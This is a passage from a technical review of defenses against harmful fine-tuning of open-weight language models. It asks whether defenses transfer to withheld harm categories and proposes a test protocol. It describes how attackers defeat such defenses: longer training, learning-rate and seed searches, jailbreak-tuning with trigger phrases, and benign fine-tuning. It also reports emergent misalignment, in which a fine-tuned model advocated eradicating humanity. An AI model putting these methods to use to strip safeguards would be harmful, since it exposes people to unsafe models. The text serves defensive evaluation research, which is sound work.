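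BECON measures flatness only on the harmful batches it has, and flatness on those batches does not imply flatness on other kinds of harm. The average gradient on questions about fraud can be close to zero at weights where the gradient on questions about poisons is large. Security vectors also leave a small gradient, but they do so by making the model already comply with harmful requests, and it is reasonable to expect that compliance to extend to other harms. There is less reason to expect this of BECON's flatness, unless different harms produce similar gradients.

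### What is fitted to the sample

| Defense | Harmful data in the published version | What the defender fits to it | When an unseen harm should be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vectors | 100 question-answer pairs | The answer tokens that the adapter makes probable | The adapter already makes its answers probable |
| RepNoise | 10,000 questions, each with a harmful and a safe answer | Representations of the harmful answers in every layer | Its answers run through the same representations |
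| TAR | Technical text for each field, or harmful chat answers | Simulated attacks, including their text, length and settings | Training on it moves the weights much as the simulations did |
| SEAM | 4,000 question-answer pairs | The direction of the harmful gradient | Its gradient also opposes the harmless one |
| CTRAP | 5,000 question-answer pairs | The direction of one simulated harmful step | Its steps lead to the same region of collapse |
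| Null-space gate | 100 question-answer pairs, with 100 more for the BeaverTails threshold | The space that the harmful hidden states span, and a threshold | Its hidden states lie mostly inside that space |
| BECON | Batches of harmful data | The size of harmful gradients, and curvature near the released weights | Its loss is also flat and ill-conditioned there |
| SpecDef | None | Nothing | Always, but harmless training slows down too |

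## Whether different harms share what a defense blocks

A defense built from examples of some harms should also cover an unseen harm if training on the unseen harm changes the model in much the same way as training on those examples. There is an argument that it will. Ten examples can't teach a model much about weapons or fraud, so a small attack must mostly unlock what the model already knows. If the model uses the same few internal features to refuse all kinds of requests, any attack has to disable those features. A defense that prevents training on fraud from disabling them should then also prevent training on animal abuse from disabling them.

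Both premises hold up fairly well for ordinary harmful questions. The conclusion is less certain, because few of these defenses protect refusal features specifically. They obstruct the changes that training on the sample would have made, and other harms may not involve all of those changes. Removing refusals is also not enough for an attacker who wants to teach the model something new.

### Unlocking and acquisition

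Rosati and colleagues used linear probes to check whether harmful fine-tuning teaches a model anything new about harmfulness. A linear probe is a simple classifier that separates two classes of input along one direction in a model's activations. They ran 15,000 BeaverTails examples, half of them unsafe, through each model and averaged the activations at each layer. They then trained a probe for each layer on 80% of the examples to tell unsafe from safe, and tested it on the rest. An attack did not raise the probes' accuracy on either the original model or one defended with RepNoise. They conclude that harmful fine-tuning adds no new information about harmfulness and only uses what the model already has.

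That conclusion applies only to recognizing harm, which is all the probes measure. A model can recognize a question about nerve agents as harmful without having the information needed to make them. Recognition also has little to do with refusal. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained a probe on each of six aligned models and applied it unchanged after an attack with 100 harmful examples. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was still between 0.75 and 0.995. A model can evidently have the information that separates these prompts without having learned to refuse, since probes on three base models without any safety training reached 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the aligned versions. A classifier given only which words occurred reached about 0.84.

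Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is better evidence of unlocking. They ran the original and attacked models side by side and, at one layer, replaced the attacked model's hidden state with the original's at every step of the answer. When that layer was deep enough, the attacked model refused again, even though the layers after it still carried the attacker's changes. Those layers could therefore still produce a refusal when they received the right input. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes how the damage begins in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the model trained on just ten harmful examples, harmful prompts activated its refusal directions less and less.

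Teaching a model a new harmful skill depends on the subject in a way that unlocking an existing one may not. A model has little to learn from tokens it already predicts with high probability, which is the principle behind security vectors. When a model could answer a question but refuses, the compliant opening is improbable and the rest follows fairly easily, so training mostly changes whether the model refuses or complies. When the model lacks a fact, tokens in the middle of the answer are improbable too, and the gradient on them depends on the fact. Learning to culture a pathogen may have little in common with learning to write malware. There is no obvious reason a defense fitted to one would work against the other, so only tests on new skills can show whether it does.

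A model can also switch from refusing to complying after its opening words. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a model trained on harmful code gave refusal an initial probability above 0.9 for 32 of 110 harmful requests. In 22 of those 32 cases, it began to refuse and then supplied the harmful content.

### What refusals have in common

In this literature, a feature is usually a direction in activation space. To find a refusal direction, researchers average a model's activations over prompts it refuses, then subtract the average over prompts it answers. Adding this direction makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes it refuse less. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crimes and requests too vague to answer. On Gemma-2-9B, the directions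 were only partly aligned, with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6 for most pairs. Even so, adding any one of them usually made the three tested models refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts.

Removing a direction is closer to what an attacker does, and the directions were far less interchangeable when removed. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model answered after Joad and colleagues removed a direction.

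| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Simple geometry could explain the difference. Suppose each kind of harm has a direction that is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and that all these parts are equal in length and perpendicular to one another. The directions of any two kinds then have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Removing one kind's direction from another kind's activations removes only half of the shared part. Averaging the directions of n kinds shrinks the individual parts, so removing the average direction removes n/(n + 1) of the shared part, or ten elevenths with ten kinds. A defense that blocks a single direction might likewise transfer poorly when it is built from one kind of harm and well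 when it is built from many.

The experiment does not test that directly, because the mixture included every kind of refusal in the set. The exact percentages also deserve some caution, because the paper reports that removing its main safety direction made refusals of safety-related prompts collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 2 to 14% of refusals that the same direction reversed in the common pool. Some refusal mechanisms seem to be separate. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing the features tied to one category of refusal in Gemma-2-9B selectively weakened refusals in that category.

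### What harmful requests have in common

RepNoise and the null-space gate work on representations of harmful text rather than on refusal features. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal at the end of the formatting tokens that follow it. They shifted the activations of harmless requests along each direction and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Shifting along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions were fairly consistent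 across categories of risk, whereas harmfulness directions varied more. If that is right, a defense fitted to harmful text may transfer less well than the evidence on refusals suggests.

How much harmfulness appears to vary between kinds of harm depends on how it is measured. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 narrow kinds of harm on Llama-3.1-8B and found that, in nearly every layer, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variance among them. A shared direction would favor transfer, but this one may partly reflect how the probes were trained. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts, with ten prompts from Alpaca as the harmless baseline, so anything that generally distinguishes the harmful questions from Alpaca instructions, such as phrasing, would appear in all 55 probes. The probes' average accuracy fell from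 0.90 to 0.65 on other datasets.

In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo 1*, Maruyama, Pace and colleagues tracked a harmfulness direction for each of seven BeaverTails categories across 39 training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, using up to 1,000 examples per category. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons formed a tight cluster. Hate speech and discrimination lay further out, and privacy violation was the clear outlier. Safety and instruction training moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general harmfulness direction, but the categories never merged. A defense built without examples of privacy violations would therefore probably have more trouble with that category than one built without examples of financial crime would have with financial crime.

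The same study gives a reason to doubt this prediction. The probes worked almost perfectly even on the randomly initialized model, which had learned nothing, so they must have relied on wording. Some of the distances between categories were also visible before training. When Maruyama and colleagues had a language model reword the test prompts, AUROC at some early checkpoints dropped from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, though it stayed near 1 for privacy and violence.

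Matched prompts largely avoid this problem. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same form, such as a plan for a hidden indoor cannabis farm and the same plan for tomatoes. From 100 pairs per category they computed a harm direction v for each of 11 categories, and from a mixed set a general direction g of length 1. They then removed the general part:

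r = v − (v · g)g

When Park and colleagues added the residual r to harmless requests, the models often judged those requests harmful. The residual would not have this effect if harms differed only in topic. The effect was largest for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence, and close to zero for malware, fraud and economic harm. The order of the categories was nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. So the general direction seems to capture most of what makes a model judge fraud or malware harmful, but misses part of what makes it judge hate speech harmful.

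Two harms can also look separate at one layer and converge in later ones. The residuals were perpendicular to the general direction at the layer where Park and colleagues inserted them, but most increased the activations' alignment with it in later layers. The null-space gate uses only the last layer's output, so it may find more overlap between harms than a method that compares them in the middle of the model.

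### Shared features without shared gradients

Even complete agreement about refusal would not give two harms the same gradient. For one token passing through a weight matrix, the gradient is exᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and e is the rate at which the loss changes with its output. For two tokens from different harms, this gives

cos(g₁, g₂) = cos(e₁, e₂) · cos(x₁, x₂)

Suppose training on fraud and training on animal abuse both push the output away from refusal in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9. The inputs also reflect the subject, so their cosine might be only 0.5. The cosine of the gradients is then the product of the two, 0.45, which is too low to guarantee that a defense like SEAM, with the values in the earlier example, would damage the model. Real gradients sum over many tokens and layers, and could overlap more or less.

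Protecting a feature that different harms share may also fail to stop an attack, because the attack can disable refusals elsewhere in the model. After Lee and colleagues had located the depth at which the original hidden state restored refusals, they froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, this meant freezing 18 of 32 layers. Training on 100 harmful examples still reduced the refusal rate from more than 90% to at most 1%, and the depth at which refusals could be restored moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. Freezing did help against smaller attacks. On this model, it preserved refusals after training on ten examples but not after 25. It also made answers less harmful on all six models, according to a safety classifier, even where the models no longer explicitly refused.

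*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (2025) reports that, in five open-weight models, the directions that amplify safe behavior also amplify unsafe behavior, and that no subspace governs safety alone. A defense broad enough to cover all harms might therefore also hinder harmless training.

### How far attacks spread

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of harm can easily make it comply with requests for another. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on three harmful datasets of 300 examples each, with the same training settings. Two of the datasets concerned code and cybersecurity, and the third contained general harmful instructions with compliant answers. They tested each copy on three sets of requests for malicious code. The general data produced the highest attack success rate on every set (98.5%, 91.6% and 97.2%). This is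 only one model, and the datasets probably differ in more than subject, for instance in how fully their answers comply. Still, the attack plainly didn't need examples about code to make the model write malicious code.

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, even when nobody asks for harm. This is called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, by Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o trained on insecure code suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals and describes three competing explanations from 2025 and 2026. The first is that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already contains. The other two attribute the behavior to the intent or context that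 the training data imply, and to properties of the training process. Each explanation is based on different models and data, so it is still an open question which is correct.

If all harmful data strengthen the same persona, a defense that blocks that persona could work against many kinds of harm. But if the effect depends on the intent the data imply, data that imply a different intent might get past the defense. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifts the activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts in overlapping directions, which is consistent with a shared mechanism. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model's geometry before fine-tuning did not predict how broadly each training set's effects would spread. The two sets with the broadest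 effects scored no higher than the harmless control.

Misalignment also spreads unevenly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). The researchers trained models on bad answers from one of the 12 combinations and tested them on all 12. Misalignment carried over well between subjects but less well between tasks, so a model trained on bad medical tutoring was more likely to give misaligned answers in financial tutoring than in medical critique. In a parallel experiment with artificial data, misalignment spread further from tasks the model had learned well, as one would expect if broad effects come more from unlocking what a model has already learned than from teaching it something new.

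### Why protection may spread less

A defense built against one attack may not protect against others, even if training on one harm damages refusals for every harm because they share a mechanism. An attacker can still reach that mechanism by any route the defense leaves open.

The same overlap between two harms can help the attacker more than the defender. Suppose the harms have gradients of equal length with cosine similarity c. A small training step on the first harm lowers the loss on the second by c times as much as a direct step would. If a defense built from the first harm blocks all movement along that harm's gradient, a direct attack with the second harm still makes 1 − c² of its normal progress. With c = 0.45, a step on the first harm makes 45% as much progress on the second as a direct step, but the defense blocks only 20% of the direct attack's progress. The attacker can compensate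 by training about 25% longer.

There is some evidence that protection spreads too. Askin and colleagues found that training a misaligned model on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of prompts. But this repairs a model after an attack and does not prevent another one. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* gives more direct evidence with SafeHold, a defense for hosted services. During the customer's fine-tuning, the provider also trains the model to refuse eight fixed prompts from a general collection of harmful requests. Across five models, the average attack success rate on malicious code was 95% without SafeHold and 23% with it. Because the attack data were also general, this result shows that protection extended to a different subject in evaluation, but leaves open whether SafeHold would withstand fine-tuning on a different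 subject.

To separate the two, a study has to vary the construction data, the attack data and the evaluation prompts independently. If i, j and k stand for the kinds of harm in each, the suppression share becomes

S(i, j, k) = 1 − (dᵢⱼₖ − pₖ)/(uⱼₖ − pₖ)

Attack spread is the rise uⱼₖ − pₖ in an undefended model when j and k differ. Defense transfer is how well S holds up when j differs from i, compared with an attack on the covered harm that has the same budget and evaluation prompts. For the 14 BeaverTails categories, a complete grid would take 14 defended models and 210 attacks, 14 of them on the undefended model, and every attacked model would answer all 14 sets of prompts. Askin and colleagues' grid is an example of the undefended part.

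The undefended part can also help separate unlocking from acquisition, if the judges score correctness and not just compliance. If a model trained on fraud answers weapons questions as correctly as one trained on weapons, the weapons training only unlocked answers the model could already give. If the weapons data does better, the difference is an upper estimate of acquisition, since part of it may come from refusal features specific to weapons. The code study shows no sign of acquisition by this measure, because the general data did better than the code data. However, its judge rated how fully the answers met the harmful request and did not run the code.

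## Setting up a held-out test: splits, attack strength and scoring

The suppression share S(i, j, k) also depends on choices unrelated to the kind of harm. A researcher has to decide which examples count as new, how hard to attack and how to score the answers. In published cases, changing one of these choices has been enough to make a working defense appear to fail, or the reverse.

### Withholding the right data

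To test whether a defense transfers, the researcher has to withhold attack data from the defender, because new evaluation prompts alone are not enough. The main RepNoise experiment used new evaluation questions, but the defense and the attack shared their samples, which Rosati and colleagues call the best case for the defender. The experiment therefore shows that the result is not limited to particular answers in the training data, but not what happens when an attacker uses different data.

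Nguyen and colleagues reported a more basic problem, which is that the subsets of harmful data commonly used for alignment, attack and evaluation overlap. They credit the observation to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined RepNoise and TAR. Part of the overlap was deliberate, since Rosati and colleagues drew both defense and attack samples from one collection of 18,106 pairs. Some later studies reuse the harmful data that Rosati and colleagues filtered from BeaverTails, including the work on Booster, a defense that limits how much a simulated harmful step can lower the harmful loss.

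The effect of overlap depends on which sets share examples. If the defender trained on the attack data, the defense looks stronger than it would against new data. If the defender trained on refusals to the evaluation prompts, the model may refuse those prompts but comply with others. If the attacker trained on the evaluation prompts, the model can repeat memorized answers, which exaggerates the damage both with and without the defense.

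For RepNoise, sharing samples between defense and attack seems to have mattered little. When Rosati and colleagues built the defense from 5,000 random samples and attacked with 5,000 others, the model's harmfulness score ended between 0.08 and 0.12, about the same as with shared samples. At the lowest learning rate in that test, the undefended model reached only 0.35 after 5,000 samples, although in the main experiment it had reached 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.74 after 10,000. More data should not do less damage, so the score from a single run can evidently be off by a good deal.

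To avoid the overlap, Nguyen and colleagues made separate sets of 4,972 samples for the defense, 4,986 for the attack and 699 questions for evaluation. All three sets still come from BeaverTails, so the split separates samples but not kinds of harm.

Withholding a kind of harm is harder because the BeaverTails labels overlap. Suppose a researcher withholds hate speech and then attacks with it, and half the attack's effect comes from pairs that also carry the discrimination label, which the defense covers. If the defense blocks 80% of that half and none of the rest, the suppression share is 0.4 even though nothing has transferred. The researcher should therefore attack only with pairs that carry no covered label, though this leaves a smaller and less typical attack set. Broader groups reduce the problem, and Rosati and colleagues withheld harms under five broad headings, including crime and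 privacy.

Choosing a defense's settings can also leak information about the withheld harm. For RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues searched a grid of 630 combinations of loss weights, learning rates and training lengths. If a defender picks the combination that best resists the withheld harm, the defense depends on that harm even though no example of it was in the training data. The defender should therefore use only the covered harms to choose settings.

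A good split also needs a control that runs the same attack on a defense built to cover that kind of harm. Rosati and colleagues included one in a test with HEx-PHI, a set of 330 questions. An attack with 100 of the questions broke the version of RepNoise built from BeaverTails, but it failed after they extended the defense with the other 230. RepNoise can therefore resist such an attack. However, the extension used a learning rate 15 times as high, so the two versions differ in more than their data.

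### Making the attack strong enough

An attack that barely affects the undefended model can't be used to test a defense. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the useful learning rates lie in a fairly narrow range. In a sweep by Rosati and colleagues, the undefended model's harmfulness score was 0.03 after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.72 at 4 × 10⁻⁵. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, the model no longer wrote fluent text.

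A defense can shift this range, so the researcher has to search for the best rate separately on the defended model. For example, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports attacks that retrained a TAR-defended model on hazardous biology. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose only from 0.290 to 0.307 after 510 steps, so TAR would have seemed to work if no other rate had been tried. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy reached 0.609 after about 126 steps, and at three higher rates it passed 0.6 within 66 to 76 steps.

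#### Longer training

The simplest way to strengthen an attack is to continue it, and Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested how well defenses survive this in *A Few Steps Further*. They built six defenses on each of four open-weight models. The six included Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP and VAA, which gives extra weight to the refusals that fine-tuning erases most easily. They then trained an adapter on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails pairs for three epochs, or passes through the data, which took 3,375 steps. They repeated this at three learning rates.

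Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs on defended models, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest rise was 0.022. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended at 0.515 to 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. If the original model scored about 0.05 before the attack, the suppression share was below 0.03.

VAA on Zephyr, another of the four models, was the main exception. Its harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. But even before any attack, the defense had cut the model's average accuracy on four ability tests from 0.664 to 0.425. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that an attack longer than three epochs might still succeed.

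A transfer test needs more than one budget, because a defense may hold against every kind of harm when the budget is very small and fail against all of them when it is very large. In both cases, the results for covered and withheld harms look alike. A difference can appear only while the defense still holds against the covered harm, so the researcher should plot S against the number of steps and compare how many steps it takes for the defense to fail on each harm.

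The checkpoints in *A Few Steps Further* are not ideal for this purpose because 15 of the 21 fall within the first 337 steps, while the learning rate was still gradually rising. An attacker who planned a short run would raise the learning rate faster and might do the same damage in fewer steps.

Nguyen and colleagues found similar erosion in their own defense, BECON. A classifier flagged 1.0% of the model's answers as harmful after five epochs of harmful training, 27.5% after 20 epochs and 52.5% after 100. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

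#### Random seeds

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Nguyen and colleagues repeated two of their attacks with three seeds. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, RepNoise looked far better than BECON with one seed, giving 9.6% harmful answers to BECON's 34.3%. With the other two seeds, RepNoise gave 46.2% and 42.2%, while BECON stayed near 33%.

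Variation on this scale can easily hide a transfer effect. The standard deviation for RepNoise was 20 points, so an average over three seeds has a standard error of about 12 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 16. A 20-point gap between a covered and a withheld category would therefore be very weak evidence of a real difference.

Rosati and colleagues had already acknowledged that RepNoise's performance depends on the random seed. With a seed of 17, it withstood three epochs at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, but with a seed of 7 it failed after one. They used 42, a conventional choice, for their published results.

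The original code for attacking RepNoise did not shuffle the training data, so every repetition gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They found the same weakness in TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported accuracies near the 25% expected from guessing for two attacks on its biosecurity version, and about 45% for a third. The highest accuracy across five runs exceeded 60% for all three.

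An attacker with open weights can run an attack many times and keep the best result. If each try succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.3, this is 83% after five tries. For a security claim, the worst result over attack seeds therefore matters more than the average. This doesn't apply to the seeds used to build the defense, because the defender releases only one model and can choose the best one, provided that it also withstands attacks that weren't used to choose it.

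#### Training details

Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's apparent strength to numerical instability. Early in two of the original attacks, the gradients were extremely large and the loss shot up. They suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model, which would explain why the attacker's loss stayed so high. When they lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and then gradually lowered the learning rate, the loss declined smoothly toward zero and the attack succeeded consistently. Replacing the original training code with a standard trainer also made attacks on both defenses more reliable.

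An attacker can update all the weights or train only an adapter, and a defense may resist one but not the other. Of the 28 attacks in the TAR evaluation, 20 were variations of one approach on one dataset, and only two trained an adapter. Both adapter attacks broke the defense but hardly affected the published average.

Nguyen and colleagues mostly attacked BECON with adapters. They also ran attacks that updated all the weights using 100 harmful samples, after which fewer than 6% of the model's answers were harmful. These results would be more convincing if they included the same attack on an undefended model. When Rosati and colleagues attacked the undefended Llama-2-7b-chat with 100 BeaverTails samples, its harmfulness score rose only from 0.04 to 0.06, so an attack of this size may be too weak to test a defense.

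The attack data doesn't have to be harmful either. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples and restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. A test that uses only harmful attack data can miss this weakness.

#### TamperBench

TamperBench is the most systematic current protocol. Hossain and colleagues run nine kinds of attack on each model, and an optimizer tries 40 settings for each kind, for a total of 360 trials per model. From each search they keep the most harmful result within the 10% limit on lost ability. They report the worst case over all attacks and the average over the malicious ones, which gives an idea of how long an attacker would have to search. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, in which the training prompts also contain a trick to get around refusals, such as a trigger phrase or an unusual style.

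A transfer test can use TamperBench's hyperparameter search, although TamperBench itself doesn't measure transfer because its five defended models were built from whatever data their developers used. The test should give each kind of harm the same number of trials, but the settings can differ, since the best learning rate for one dataset may be a poor one for another. The highest of 40 noisy scores will tend to be too high, so the researcher should rerun the winning settings with new seeds and score the resulting models on new prompts.

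### Scoring the answers

For the harmfulness score, Rosati and colleagues trained a small classifier on about 330,000 BeaverTails pairs from all 14 categories, including those they withheld from RepNoise. This does not directly help the defense, and any scorer must be able to recognize the withheld harm. But the attack data came from BeaverTails too, so the classifier can give a high harmfulness score to a model that merely imitates the dataset's text.

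As a control, Rosati and colleagues trained a model with random initial weights on 10,000 harmful samples. The model had no prior knowledge to unlock, yet it scored 0.82 to 0.86, higher than the attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, which scored 0.72 to 0.74.

Other broken text scores zero. In the sweep of learning rates, RepNoise scored 0.00 at 4 × 10⁻⁵ and again at 7 × 10⁻⁵, where the undefended model scored 0.72 and 0.77. Rosati and colleagues marked both RepNoise results as disfluent. The attack had left the defended model unable to write fluently, so the zeros are not evidence that it still refused. Some defenders would be content with that outcome, but readers cannot tell it from refusal by the harmfulness score alone.

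Rosati and colleagues also compared four scorers on answers to the same 300 questions. The last column gives the suppression share calculated from their averages.

| Scorer | Before attack | Undefended, after attack | RepNoise, after attack | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails classifier (0 to 1) | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge (1 to 5) | 1.23 | 4.27 | 1.81 | 0.81 |
| Perspective API, a toxicity rater (0 to 1) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.78 |
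| OpenAI's moderation tool (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The classifier's and the judge's scores broadly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.77, although RepNoise looks somewhat weaker under the judge. Scores from the two moderation tools barely change after the attack, so the shares computed from them are meaningless. Both tools mainly detect offensive or prohibited wording, which instructions for a crime may not contain.

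Zloczower et al. and Hossain et al. both use StrongREJECT, which rates how useful an answer is for the harmful request, based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. In the version that Zloczower et al. ran, a small language model assigns probabilities to five grades from 0 to 1, and the score is their weighted average. If the model splits its probability equally between 0.5 and 0.75, the answer scores 0.625. StrongREJECT suits transfer tests better than the BeaverTails classifier because its standard of harm does not come from the attack data.

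StrongREJECT scores from different studies are still hard to compare. The undefended Llama-3.1 ended at 0.528 in *A Few Steps Further*, while every model in TamperBench exceeded 0.74 under its worst attack. The attack data may explain part of the gap, because BeaverTails answers are short and a model that learns to answer so briefly can't be very specific.

A similar ceiling probably affects the percentages that Nguyen and colleagues report for open weights. After 100 epochs, the rate of harmful answers was 52 to 59% under each of five defenses. Without an undefended model for comparison, a reader could take 55% as a sign of partial protection, when it may be the highest rate this attack can produce.

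Tests of hazardous knowledge have a different weakness, because a model that can produce the right answer may not give it in the expected format. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions when Qi and colleagues took the most probable answer letter. When they instead put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o pick out the answer from its full response, accuracy rose above 45% without further training.

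#### Measuring ability as well

Each harmfulness score needs an ability score from the same checkpoint. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked VAA on Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241. The model had most likely collapsed rather than partly recovered its refusals, because its average accuracy on the ability tests fell over the whole run from 0.455 to 0.255, which is roughly what guessing gives on four-option questions.

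CTRAP is designed to cause collapse, but it caused only a little on Zephyr. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, and accuracy fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a relative loss of about 13%. A 10% cap on that loss would exclude the final checkpoint, although an earlier one might qualify.

Such a cap also depends on the baseline used to measure loss. Hossain and colleagues use the model as it was before tampering, which for a defended model means after the defense was applied. By this standard, VAA on Zephyr would start with no loss, although its accuracy was already 36% below the undefended model's. Comparing every model with the original, undefended one avoids crediting a defense for damage it caused.

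Ability scores are also noisy. With a few hundred questions, the standard error is about two percentage points. For a model that answers 40% correctly, a 10% relative loss is only four points. Using the same questions before and after the attack removes some of the noise, but checkpoints close to the cap should still be tested on more questions.

### How the main studies compare

Few of these experiments test a defense against a kind of harm it was not built from, and none of those few includes a systematic search for the strongest attack.

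| Study | Construction data | Attack data | What was withheld | Attack budget | Scorer | Seeds or tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosati and colleagues, main test | 10,000 BeaverTails pairs | Up to 10,000 of the same samples | Evaluation prompts only | 1 epoch, three learning rates | BeaverTails classifier | 1 |
| Rosati and colleagues, withheld harms | BeaverTails without the attacked harm | 1,000 samples of that harm | A kind of harm | Three learning rates | BeaverTails classifier | 1 |
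| Rosati and colleagues, HEx-PHI | BeaverTails | 100 HEx-PHI questions with harmful answers | The dataset | 25 epochs | BeaverTails classifier | 1 |
| Qi and colleagues, RepNoise | As in the main test | The same samples, shuffled, or 100 harmless examples | Evaluation prompts, or all harmful data | Three learning rates, two trainers | BeaverTails classifier and two other benchmarks | 5 |
| Qi and colleagues, TAR | Biology text | The same hazardous text, or harmless text | Test questions, or all hazardous text | 1,000 steps, six configurations | Multiple-choice accuracy | 5 |
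| Nguyen and colleagues, open weights | 4,972 BeaverTails samples | Other BeaverTails samples | Samples | Up to 100 epochs, six learning rates | Classifier from the BeaverTails project | 1, but 3 for two attacks |
| Nguyen and colleagues, shifted data | 4,972 BeaverTails samples | 100 examples from another source, mixed with harmless data | The dataset | 20 epochs | Classifier from the BeaverTails project | 3 |
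| Zloczower and colleagues | BeaverTails for most defenses | 9,000 other BeaverTails pairs | Samples | 3,375 steps, three learning rates | StrongREJECT and ability tests | 1 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Differs between the five defenses | Nine kinds of attack | Not controlled | Search over attack settings | StrongREJECT with a cap on ability loss | 40 tries per attack |

### A minimum protocol

The most useful comparison is between two versions of a defense under the same attack. One version covers the attacked harm, and serves as the in-distribution control, while the other does not. Both then have the same starting score p and the same undefended result u, so the difference between their suppression shares is

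S_with − S_without = (d_without − d_with)/(u − p)

where d_with and d_without are the harmfulness scores of the two attacked models. If p = 0.05, u = 0.55, d_with = 0.15 and d_without = 0.30, the shares are 0.80 and 0.50, so leaving the harm out of the construction data cost 0.30. Comparing attacks with two different harms would mix this cost with differences between the attacks themselves.

A test along these lines needs at least the following steps.

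1. Split the data by question, so that all answers to a question stay in the same set. Keep the withheld label out of one version's construction data and all covered labels out of the attack data. Check the three sets for duplicates and close paraphrases.
2. Build both versions from the same number of examples, with the same settings. The version that covers the harm must still use different samples from the attacker.
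3. Run every attack on the undefended model as well. If the attack does little damage there, strengthen it before drawing any conclusion.
4. Give each model the same number of search trials over learning rate, warm-up, training length and sample size, with both full and adapter training. Then double the number of steps and see whether harmfulness still rises, a check that Zloczower and colleagues take from research on adversarial examples.
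5. Build each version with at least three seeds and repeat the best attack on each model with at least five. Report the worst result as well as the average.
6. Score covered and withheld harms separately, with a scorer that did not learn from the attack dataset. Read some of the answers, especially those that score zero.
7. Measure ability at every checkpoint, and count an attack as successful only if the model keeps at least 90% of the original model's ability. Report collapse as a separate outcome.

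For one withheld category, this means attacking seven models: the undefended one and three seeds of each version. With 40 search trials and five repetitions per model, that makes 315 attacks. A researcher without the resources to do this for several categories would do better to withhold fewer and keep all three seeds, because a single run per category can't distinguish a failure to transfer from bad luck.

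## Results when categories are withheld from one dataset

In published results, RepNoise and SEAM both appear to transfer well to BeaverTails categories that were left out of the data used to build them. The scores are hard to interpret, though, because some low scores come from models that can no longer produce coherent text, and because an omitted category differs from the included ones in little besides topic.

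### Attacks with a missing category

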